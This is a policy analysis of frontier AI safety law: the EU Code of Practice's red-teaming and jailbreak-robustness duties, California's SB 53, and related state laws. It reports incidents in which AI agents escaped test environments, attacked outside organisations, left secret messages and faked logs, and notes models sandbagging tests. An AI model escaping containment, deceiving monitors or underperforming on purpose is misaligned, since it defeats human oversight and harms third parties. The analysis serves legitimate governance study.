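Developers must also look for other systemic risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights. Jailbreaks matter most for weapons and cyberattacks, where an attacker needs the model's help and has to get past its refusals, and less for loss of control, which can happen without an attacker.

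### How hard the testers must try

For each systemic risk, the developer must run "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations". These can include benchmarks, red-teaming and experiments on how much a model helps novices. The developer must also run open-ended tests to look for unexpected behaviour. The Code lists red-teaming only as an example, but a signatory cannot leave it out, because Article 55 makes adversarial testing compulsory.

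The Code also gives "state of the art" an unusually strict meaning. For high-risk systems, the Act measures providers against the *generally acknowledged* state of the art. The Code's glossary uses "best practice" for the methods that providers accept as best, and defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". A developer that only tests as well as its competitors therefore falls short. However, the glossary gives no way to decide where the forefront lies at a given time, and the developer makes the first judgement.

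Test results depend heavily on what the Code calls elicitation, the work of bringing out everything a model can do. A model may fail a dangerous task because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it poor instructions, no tools or too little time. It may also recognise the test and underperform. Results also depend on the number of attempts. If a model solves a task in 20% of independent attempts, it will solve it at least once in five attempts about 67% of the time. A developer that reports only the first figure makes its model look much less dangerous than it would be in the hands of a criminal who keeps trying. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's comparison of eight developers' published practices with the Code's standard, lists results over five attempts among the better practices.

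The Code therefore requires testers to "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". They must also test the model with the tools that customers are likely to give it. This is the closest the chapter comes to specifying how much red-teaming is enough. For example, a developer that lists organised criminals among the likely attackers could hardly justify spending less on testing than the $14,000 or more that FAR.AI estimated an attacker would need. However, the developer also writes the scenarios, and a developer that assumes an amateur attacker can stop testing much earlier.

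Testers must examine the safeguards as well as the model's abilities, "including under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". In a fine-tuning attack, someone retrains the model on new examples until it stops refusing. The more the developer relies on the safeguards, the more thoroughly they must be tested. A light check of the filters can be enough if the developer argues that its model has too little chemistry knowledge to be dangerous, but they need much more testing if it concedes that the model could design a weapon and relies on the filters to prevent this.

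Under the chapter, testers also need suitable expertise, enough computing power and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, including time to design, run and analyse the tests, but this figure is guidance rather than a binding minimum.

### Outside evaluators and when a developer can do without them

A developer must also have the model tested by qualified evaluators who are financially, operationally and managerially independent of the developer. The evaluators must get the same standard of access, information and time as the developer's own team. The developer may not store or analyse their test inputs without permission. This restriction keeps the tests useful, since a developer that trained its model on the evaluators' attacks could pass the next round without making the model safer in general.

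Under one of two exceptions, a developer can skip outside evaluation if it cannot find anyone qualified, provided that it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception made sense in 2025, when few organisations could do the work, but it gives developers little reason to help the field grow.

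The other exception covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant capability tests, apart from minor increases that add no material risk, and the developer must not know of any difference that would materially raise the risk. The reference model must either have completed the Code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code's publication. An older model can therefore serve as the reference without having passed an assessment under the Code, unless there are other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This matters less every month for the leading developers, because their new models are far more capable than anything on sale in July 2025. It matters more for cheap, small models, which may have weaker safeguards than the large models they match on benchmarks.

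After release, developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with minimal safeguards, again unless the model is similarly safe or safer. Developers may not retaliate against these evaluators for testing or publishing, as long as the evaluators meet conditions such as not disrupting the service or creating significant public danger. Developers can normally delay publication of a finding by at most 30 business days. These protections are valuable to someone who discovers a jailbreak, but developers choose which evaluators get access.

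### Safeguards that hold under attack

Measure 5.1 contains the Code's main requirement on jailbreaks. Safeguards must be appropriate and "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" such as jailbreaks and attempts to retrain the model. Which safeguards are appropriate depends partly on how the developer releases the model. The Code's examples include training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and limiting access to vetted users.

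Under the glossary, this standard is less strict than the one for testing. Developers must search for weaknesses using methods at the forefront of research, but a safeguard can be "appropriate" if it only follows best practice. According to one of the chapter's recitals, however, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk.

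The meaning of "sufficiently" depends on the decision on acceptable risk. Under the Code, a developer may go ahead only if it finds each systemic risk, and the overall risk, acceptable with a safety margin that allows for "mitigations being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". The developer therefore has to show that the remaining risk is tolerable even when some attacks succeed. If it cannot, it must hold the model back, restrict it or improve the safeguards and assess it again.

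Gray Swan's figure for GPT-6.2 Astra, a 1.4% chance of success per attempt, shows how much this judgement depends on circumstances. If attempts were independent and OpenAI closed each account after five attempts, an attacker with one account would have about a 7% chance of success. An attacker who could open 20 accounts would have a 76% chance. Whether the model is sufficiently robust could therefore depend on how strictly OpenAI checks users' identities. The Code leaves the developer to make this calculation, or a better one, and to justify the result.

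Open-weight models are the hardest case. Once a developer has published a model's weights (its parameters), it cannot filter requests, ban users or recall copies, and anyone with modest skill can attempt a fine-tuning attack. Taking Measure 5.1 seriously would mean showing that the model is safe even after someone has removed its refusals. For a model with dangerous knowledge of biology, that may be impossible at present. The Code's logic suggests that developers should not publish the weights of such a model, although the Code does not forbid it.

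### Protecting the weights

Anyone who steals the weights of a closed model can remove its safeguards in the same way, so the chapter treats cybersecurity as part of safety. The developer must set a goal that names the attackers it intends to defend against, including outside criminals and its own staff. The glossary describes the outsiders as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with existing infrastructure for cyberattacks but no prior access to the target.

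The security measures include a register of every device that stores the weights, encryption, limits on who can access the weights, background checks, and sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) to stop a model from copying itself elsewhere. A developer may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives. It must also have its networks red-teamed, which is different from red-teaming the model. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anybody can already download.

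The Code would be easier to enforce if it described jailbreakers this precisely. A regulator can ask whether a company's defences would withstand ten professionals with €1 million, but for jailbreaks it must first argue with the developer about which attackers are relevant.

### What the AI Office receives

By the time it releases a model, the developer must give the AI Office a Model Report. If the AI Office considers that the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, but must immediately send an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. The report must include all relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, any available reports from outside evaluators, the safeguards and their limitations, and a comparison of the risks with and without those safeguards.

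The justification may be the most useful part of the report. The developer must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would fail. If one of those conditions occurs, or something else materially undermines the justification, the developer must update the report. The Fable 5 bypass in June 2026 shows why the wording matters. A bypass like Amazon's would have required an update if the developer's justification were that filters reliably prevent a model from finding software vulnerabilities, but it would have changed little if the justification were that weaker models already offer the same help, as Anthropic argued afterwards.

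Serious incidents have their own reporting deadlines, which run from when the developer learns that its model was involved. It has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. A successful jailbreak generally has to cause harm before it is reportable, although near misses can require the developer to reassess the model.

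Developers publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. CSET criticises this because it limits outside scrutiny.

### What following the Code is worth

Article 55(2) allows providers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published, but it grants the presumption of conformity only to providers that comply with a harmonised standard. Several commentators have blurred this distinction, and CSET wrongly lists the presumption among the Code's benefits. The Code's objectives, on the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* page, state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The Commission could therefore find that a developer breached Article 55 even if it followed every measure in the Code.

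Signing the Code still helps providers. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission promises that enforcement against companies that follow the Code will focus on whether they keep to it, so they have a reasonably clear idea of what the regulator will check. The Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it fines a provider, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories were expected to receive smaller fines.

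The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 companies as full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The list contains no major Chinese developer. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the rest "overreach", according to TechInformed. Meta refused to sign, saying that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the Code would hold back innovation, as Euronews (2025) reported. Signatories may withdraw at any time.

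A company that does not sign the Code, which Meta rejected, has the same legal duties as those that sign and must show "alternative adequate means" of meeting them. The Commission expects the company to report its measures and explain how they comply with the law, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point. The company can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models.

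Companies that signed the Code's safety chapter made the same promise of "sufficiently robust" safeguards, but their models differ widely in how hard they are to break. The two models that FAR.AI broke most cheaply, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both come from signatories. This does not prove that either company breached the Code, because a jailbreak matters under the Code only as far as it adds to a systemic risk. The Commission has not published a view on whether safeguards can be "sufficiently robust" if a jailbreak costs $58 to find, as Grok's did.

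### The Commission's powers since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could talk to providers about these duties but could not use its enforcement powers. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand information, require access to a model to run its own tests, order a provider to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market. Only the Commission, not national authorities, enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

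Providers can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Under Article 101, the Commission must first find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. This requirement suits a field without complete defences, because a provider that worked carefully should not be fined when a new jailbreak succeeds, though it might be if it never tested for a known attack. The same fines apply to providers that refuse the Commission access to a model or give it misleading information.

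The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as a first tool of choice on its page *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, with formal measures for when dialogue is not enough. Others have called for strong enforcement, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

The Commission's capacity to enforce the duty may matter as much as its willingness. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before the enforcement powers took effect. A year earlier, the chairs of the safety chapter had supported enlarging the AI Office's safety unit to 100. A small team can read a Model Report and ask good questions about it, but would struggle to repeat thousands of hours of red-teaming for every leading model. The Commission will therefore mostly have to judge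 tests that developers and their chosen evaluators ran.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first major cases under these powers arose from models escaping tests rather than from jailbreaks. In summer 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a testing environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Google reported a similar incident in September, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

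OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, Euronews reported in October. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, confirmed that the Commission had sent requests to providers of the most advanced models but did not name the two companies (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The questions covered external evaluation, monitoring of how people use models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

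On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that a Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation or found that either company broke the law.

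### Does the Act apply before release?

The companies' best defence may be that the Act did not apply to their tests. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on AI systems and models before they reach the market or enter service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", and called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as having entered service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports his argument and the Commission's answer.

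An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such a case to a virus escaping from a laboratory. This position is appealing but hard to find in the Act's text. The exemption in Article 2(8) depends on the kind of activity and on whether the model has reached the market, not on where the consequences occur. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, to gather data and check its conformity. An agent breaking into another company's computers does not fit that definition.

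The Commission has a better argument in Article 55(1)(b), which expressly covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's *development*. That word would have little effect if the Act did not apply before release. The Commission told Tech Policy Press that the duties run from the start of a model's main training until its retirement, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* reports the same position in the Commission's guidelines. On this reading, a provider that releases a model must have managed its risks throughout development, and a serious escape could be evidence that it did not. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter described a similar theory, in which the incidents could count as failures to assess risk during internal research.

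The Commission already seems to apply this broader view to incident reports. According to Soares, it has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report required by the Act about a May 2026 incident in which its models left a testing environment and interacted with RubyGems, a software package distribution service. The Act could require that report only if it covers at least some events during testing. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed on how far the AI Office can use its powers before a model's release.

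The development argument is strongest for models that are later released. It is weaker for a model that is never released, even though such a model could do just as much damage during development. The plain words of Article 2(8) also count against the argument, and only the Court of Justice can decide whether it succeeds despite them. The Article 2(8) exemption would probably not apply to a company testing a model already on sale.

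Even the narrowest reading leaves the adversarial testing duty intact. Once a provider releases a model, the Commission can ask for records of the tests it ran beforehand and penalise the provider if there are none. Under that reading, the Act would not cover harm that the tests themselves cause. This gap is awkward because the Code makes such tests more dangerous. It encourages developers to give a model tools and computing power, and to let testers use a version with few safeguards, to learn what the model can do. The chapter requires sandboxes, but lists them as a protection against a model copying out its own weights. It does not specifically address a model that attacks somebody else without copying its weights.

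### Single requests and long-running agents

These incidents also support a broader objection to the Code. Parts of it fit a person who types a forbidden request and either gets an answer or does not, but they suit agents poorly. An agent may work for many hours, read thousands of documents and take actions that look harmless individually. Gardhouse and colleagues made a similar objection to Article 15's measures. The Code's Safety and Security chapter twice gives jailbreaking as an example of adversarial pressure but never mentions prompt injection, the attack to which agents are most exposed. Developers must also list the topics on which a model should refuse, but such a list does not cover harmful actions that involve no forbidden topic, such as deleting the wrong database.

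Low failure rates can also add up to a high risk for agents that read many documents. Suppose that hidden instructions have a 0.1% chance of misleading a model each time it reads a document that contains them. An agent that reads 500 such documents has about a 39% chance of being misled at least once, if the chances are independent. A developer that tests only single exchanges could report the 0.1% rate and leave its customers to discover the higher risk themselves.

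The Code does cover agents, and the objection goes too far if it suggests otherwise. The chapter treats autonomous operation, long-term planning, tool use and the ability to evade oversight as sources of systemic risk. Its examples of evaluation include simulations and whole tasks as well as question sets, and because testers must match the expected use, a developer selling an agent has to test it as an agent. The possible safeguards include ways to identify agents and monitor incidents involving them. A strict regulator could build a demanding standard from this material, but the chapter describes these risks in general terms and does not specify how long an agent test should run or how to judge a sequence of actions that are acceptable separately but harmful together.

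The European Commission has not answered the criticism directly. It has called its thinking on regulating agents preliminary, promised to monitor developments, and invited bids for technical work that includes evaluating agents' safety and security. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators should spell out which measures they could require, possibly including a ban on internet access until a provider has solved a safety problem. The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. The Office can issue guidance sooner, and signatories can decide whether to sign any revised text.

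## California's SB 53: publish a safety framework and keep to it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a developer does not follow its published framework. Unlike the EU's Code of Practice, which requires both a safety framework and "sufficiently robust" safeguards, SB 53 sets no standard for how robust safeguards must be.

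### The bill that Newsom vetoed

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier written a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent them from causing mass casualties or comparable harm. Reasonable care is the standard of negligence law, so a developer could have followed its own safety plan fully and still have broken the law if a court found the plan too weak. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, SB 1047 would also have barred the use of models posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers. Developers would also have needed annual outside audits and a "kill switch" to shut a model down, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

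Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. He argued that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", as quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. This can't have been his main reason, because SB 53, which he signed a year later, also covers only the largest models. He also objected that SB 1047 did not rest on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". SB 53 addresses this objection better than the first, since much of it is meant to produce evidence.

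SB 53 kept the safety plan, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but dropped the duty of reasonable care, the compulsory audits, the kill switch and the board. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them.

### Which developers and which catastrophes

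*Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois use the same basic definitions.

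Most of the duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
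- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form outside AI models, as well as lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

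### Jailbreak harms below the thresholds

Most harm from jailbreaks is too small to meet the law's thresholds. If someone uses a jailbroken model to make a poison that kills 40 people and injures nobody else, the deaths fall below the casualty threshold. An attack that causes $900 million in damage falls below the damage threshold. Harms that affect people one at a time will almost never reach either threshold. Examples include dangerous medical advice, a sexual image of a classmate, or a job applicant losing an interview to someone whose CV contained hidden instructions.

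The definition also excludes some kinds of harm, however large. Suppose a criminal jailbreaks a chatbot, obtains working attack code and uses it to shut down every hospital in California, at a cost of $5 billion. This falls outside the definition because a human carried out the attack, and the Act's category for cyberattacks covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight. SB 53 therefore leaves out expert help with hacking, even though it covers expert help with a nerve agent. The EU's Code, by contrast, requires every signatory to assess the risk of a model helping with large-scale cyberattacks. An agent that plans and runs an attack for days after a single instruction is a harder case under SB 53, because lawyers could argue over whether that instruction amounts to oversight.

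A prosecutor might instead rely on the category for evading control, arguing that a jailbroken model has escaped its developer's control. But "evading" better describes a model that acts against people's wishes than one that obeys the wrong person. This argument would also make the limits on the other two categories almost pointless, since nearly every jailbreak would count as evading control.

Prompt injection could count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53 in an extreme case. If a hidden instruction made AI assistants send their users' money to a thief, that would be something like theft without human supervision. But at $500 a victim, the thief would need more than two million victims to pass the law's $1 billion damage threshold, and a court would have to treat all the thefts as a single incident.

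### What developers must publish

A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, several of which concern testing. The developer must explain how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, what mitigations it then applies, and how it reviews those mitigations before it releases the model or uses it extensively in-house. It must also describe how it uses third parties to assess the risks and the effectiveness of the mitigations. Resistance to jailbreaks is part of that effectiveness, although the Act does not contain the words "jailbreak" or "red-teaming".

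The framework must cover the developer's cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased model weights from theft or alteration by insiders or outsiders. It must also cover industry standards, internal governance, the response to serious incidents, and the risk that a model used internally gets around its developer's oversight.

When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. The system card that many developers already publish with a new model can serve as this report. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of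 any assessment of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

Developers may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reasons for it allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

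### Incidents, whistleblowers and penalties

Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering them:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour

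If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A jailbreak alone is not reportable. Nor is the theft of a model's weights until someone is hurt, even though the thief can remove the safeguards within a day.

The public will learn little from these reports. Developers and members of the public submit them confidentially through a portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Cal OES must produce an annual summary from 2027, but CalMatters reporter Johnson (2025) notes that it will be anonymised, so readers will not know which models were involved.

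SB 53 also bars developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a breach of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power over the matter. If a dismissed employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

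These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who notices that nobody ran the promised tests would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Late amendments narrowed the group of covered employees, according to Winshell (2025) in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

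Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, and only against large frontier developers, although smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish the basic transparency report. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue, whereas the EU can fine a provider up to 3%. The gap grows with the company's revenue. The Act does not define what counts as one violation, so a court would have to decide whether releasing an untested model to a million people is one violation or many.

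People harmed by a model cannot sue under SB 53. Section 5 of the Act preserves existing duties and remedies under other law, so complying with SB 53 is not itself a defence to claims brought under those laws. One idea from SB 1047 remains in the legislature's findings, which state that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". A claimant might quote this in court, but it creates no duty.

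### Does SB 53 reward vague promises?

SB 53 requires each developer to follow a safety framework it writes itself, in effect turning a voluntary corporate policy into a legal duty. It does not set a level of robustness or require any particular test. According to a later California State Assembly analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards", and developers need only explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

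The obvious objection is that holding developers to their frameworks penalises specific promises and so encourages vague ones. A developer that promises 200 hours of outside red-teaming breaks the law if it stops at 150, while one that promises "appropriate testing" can do 20 hours and argue that it complied. SB 53 also lets developers lower their own standards, as long as they publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

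KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if it neared certain red lines. SB 53 may not be the cause, since competition is at least as good an explanation, but the Act did not prevent these changes.

The Act limits how vague a framework can be. It defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and a developer can be fined for failing to publish a compliant document. If a company published only a statement of good intentions, the attorney general could argue that it had not published a framework, because the statement contained no protocols. That argument probably wouldn't work against a weak plan written in enough detail.

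Defenders of the Act value the record it creates more than the penalties. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, takes the same view. It warns that policymakers may entrench bad rules if they act too early and leave the public exposed if they wait. On this account, SB 53 lets companies design their own practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check it, so that later laws can be better. The report leaves some choices to California as it implements the Act, including how detailed the frameworks should be.

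This reply is sound but incomplete. Customers and legislators can see when a framework is vague and compare it with a competitor's. People outside government can also check a company's release reports against its framework and complain when they do not match. But the public record consists largely of summaries that developers write about themselves, and the incident reports, which would show how the safeguards performed, stay confidential. In the EU, the AI Office receives unredacted frameworks and random samples of test results. SB 53 does not require developers to send either to California.

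### A skipped test and an unexpected jailbreak

Suppose a large developer states in its framework that, before releasing any model with advanced chemistry knowledge, it will have an outside firm spend four weeks trying to break the safeguards. A competitor then announces a launch, and the developer releases its own model after only internal tests.

The developer has broken the law on the day of release, even if nobody ever gets past its safeguards. The attorney general has to prove only what the framework promised and that the test did not take place. The transparency report should make this easy, because it must summarise how far outside evaluators took part. An honest summary would show that the test did not take place, and falsely claiming that it did would probably be a second violation.

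The developer might reply that it had changed the framework first. It has 30 days to publish a material change, so it could claim that it dropped the outside test just before the launch and announce this four weeks later. The Act does not clearly rule this out. A court could well hold that the duty to comply applies to the framework the public can read, because otherwise a developer could escape any promise by amending the framework in private. A dated record of the decision would matter a great deal in either case.

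Suppose the outside firm spends its four weeks testing and finds three ways past the safeguards, which the developer blocks. Two weeks after release, a stranger finds a fourth and obtains detailed instructions for making a nerve agent. The developer kept its promise, so it has not breached SB 53. If nobody is hurt, it does not have to report the jailbreak. If the stranger uses the nerve agent and seriously injures 60 people, the developer must report the incident within 15 days, but SB 53 provides no penalty for the failure of the safeguards.

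The answer would change if the developer had promised a result, such as never releasing a model whose safeguards an expert could defeat. Almost no careful developer would promise that, because government testers have found universal jailbreaks in nearly every system they have tested. Developers therefore have good reason to promise effort rather than results, and SB 53 then holds them only to what they promised.

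### The first year

Leading developers had published safety frameworks voluntarily before the Act, so its first effect was to make those documents enforceable. The first prominent allegation of a breach came within six weeks of the Act taking effect. On 10 February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

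OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to keep them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the high-risk threshold and that OpenAI appeared to have released it without those safeguards. OpenAI told Fortune that the group had misread the framework. In the safety report released with the model, OpenAI had said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred together with long-range autonomy. It also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

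The dispute concerns a model's own misbehaviour rather than jailbreaks, but it tests the mechanism that would apply to both. It also shows how a developer can benefit from unclear drafting, since OpenAI could defend itself by interpreting its own document. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model. The text of SB 53 gives the group some support, because the good-faith exception covers false statements but not failure to follow a framework. An honest misreading might therefore reduce the penalty without excusing the breach. But the Act has no rule that ambiguity counts against the company that wrote the document.

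Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that the potential violation was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office replied that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Attorney General Rob Bonta had earlier announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". No penalty under SB 53 had become public by 6 December 2026.

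In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the incident rules, according to Mission Local. Nobody was killed or injured, which rules out most categories of reportable incident. KQED attributes the outcome partly to the exception for safety evaluations.

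That exception is narrower than KQED's account suggests. It covers evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Mission Local reports that, according to the research nonprofit METR, the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. This looks much like using deception to subvert monitoring. Cal OES could still argue that the episode did not show materially increased catastrophic risk. Snow also spoke before METR published its findings in late August. But the state's conclusion is less obvious than the coverage implied, and a developer reading the Act cautiously might have filed a report.

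Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. Nobody can check that now, and he has an interest in saying so, but compulsory audits would have given outsiders a chance to examine OpenAI's testing environment. In November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53.

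OpenAI asked for a stricter law in August, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but not a member of the public who jailbreaks a model to get help with a weapon.

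Newsom has since moved back towards parts of the bill he vetoed, as LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) observed. On 18 September, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) directed officials to study a kill switch, independent verification of safety frameworks, and widening the definition of critical safety incidents to include loss of control. The resulting recommendations appeared on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would have the state, rather than companies, set baseline safety standards. Developers would have to undergo independent testing throughout training and deployment, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

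These are recommendations, and most would need new legislation. Newsom has already signed SB 813, which provides for certifying independent organisations to assess AI systems, and the executive order requires officials to publish the criteria for those organisations by 1 May 2027. If lawmakers also adopt the baseline standards, a developer in California could break the law even while following its own safety framework, if that framework was too weak to meet the standards.

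## New York, Illinois and the bills in Congress that could displace state law

New York and Illinois have adopted most of California's law, SB 53, including its definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer and catastrophic risk. New York first passed a stricter law that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk, then repealed it. Illinois added a yearly outside audit, a requirement that California's legislature had passed in 2024 but left out of SB 53. Both states' laws apply from 1 January 2027. A bill in Congress would stop all three states from enforcing much of these laws.

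### The release ban that New York repealed

The New York State Legislature passed the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, in June 2025. That first version barred large developers from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The cause had to be a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Developers also had to put "appropriate safeguards" in place before release. A developer could therefore have followed its own safety plan and still broken the law, as under the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed.

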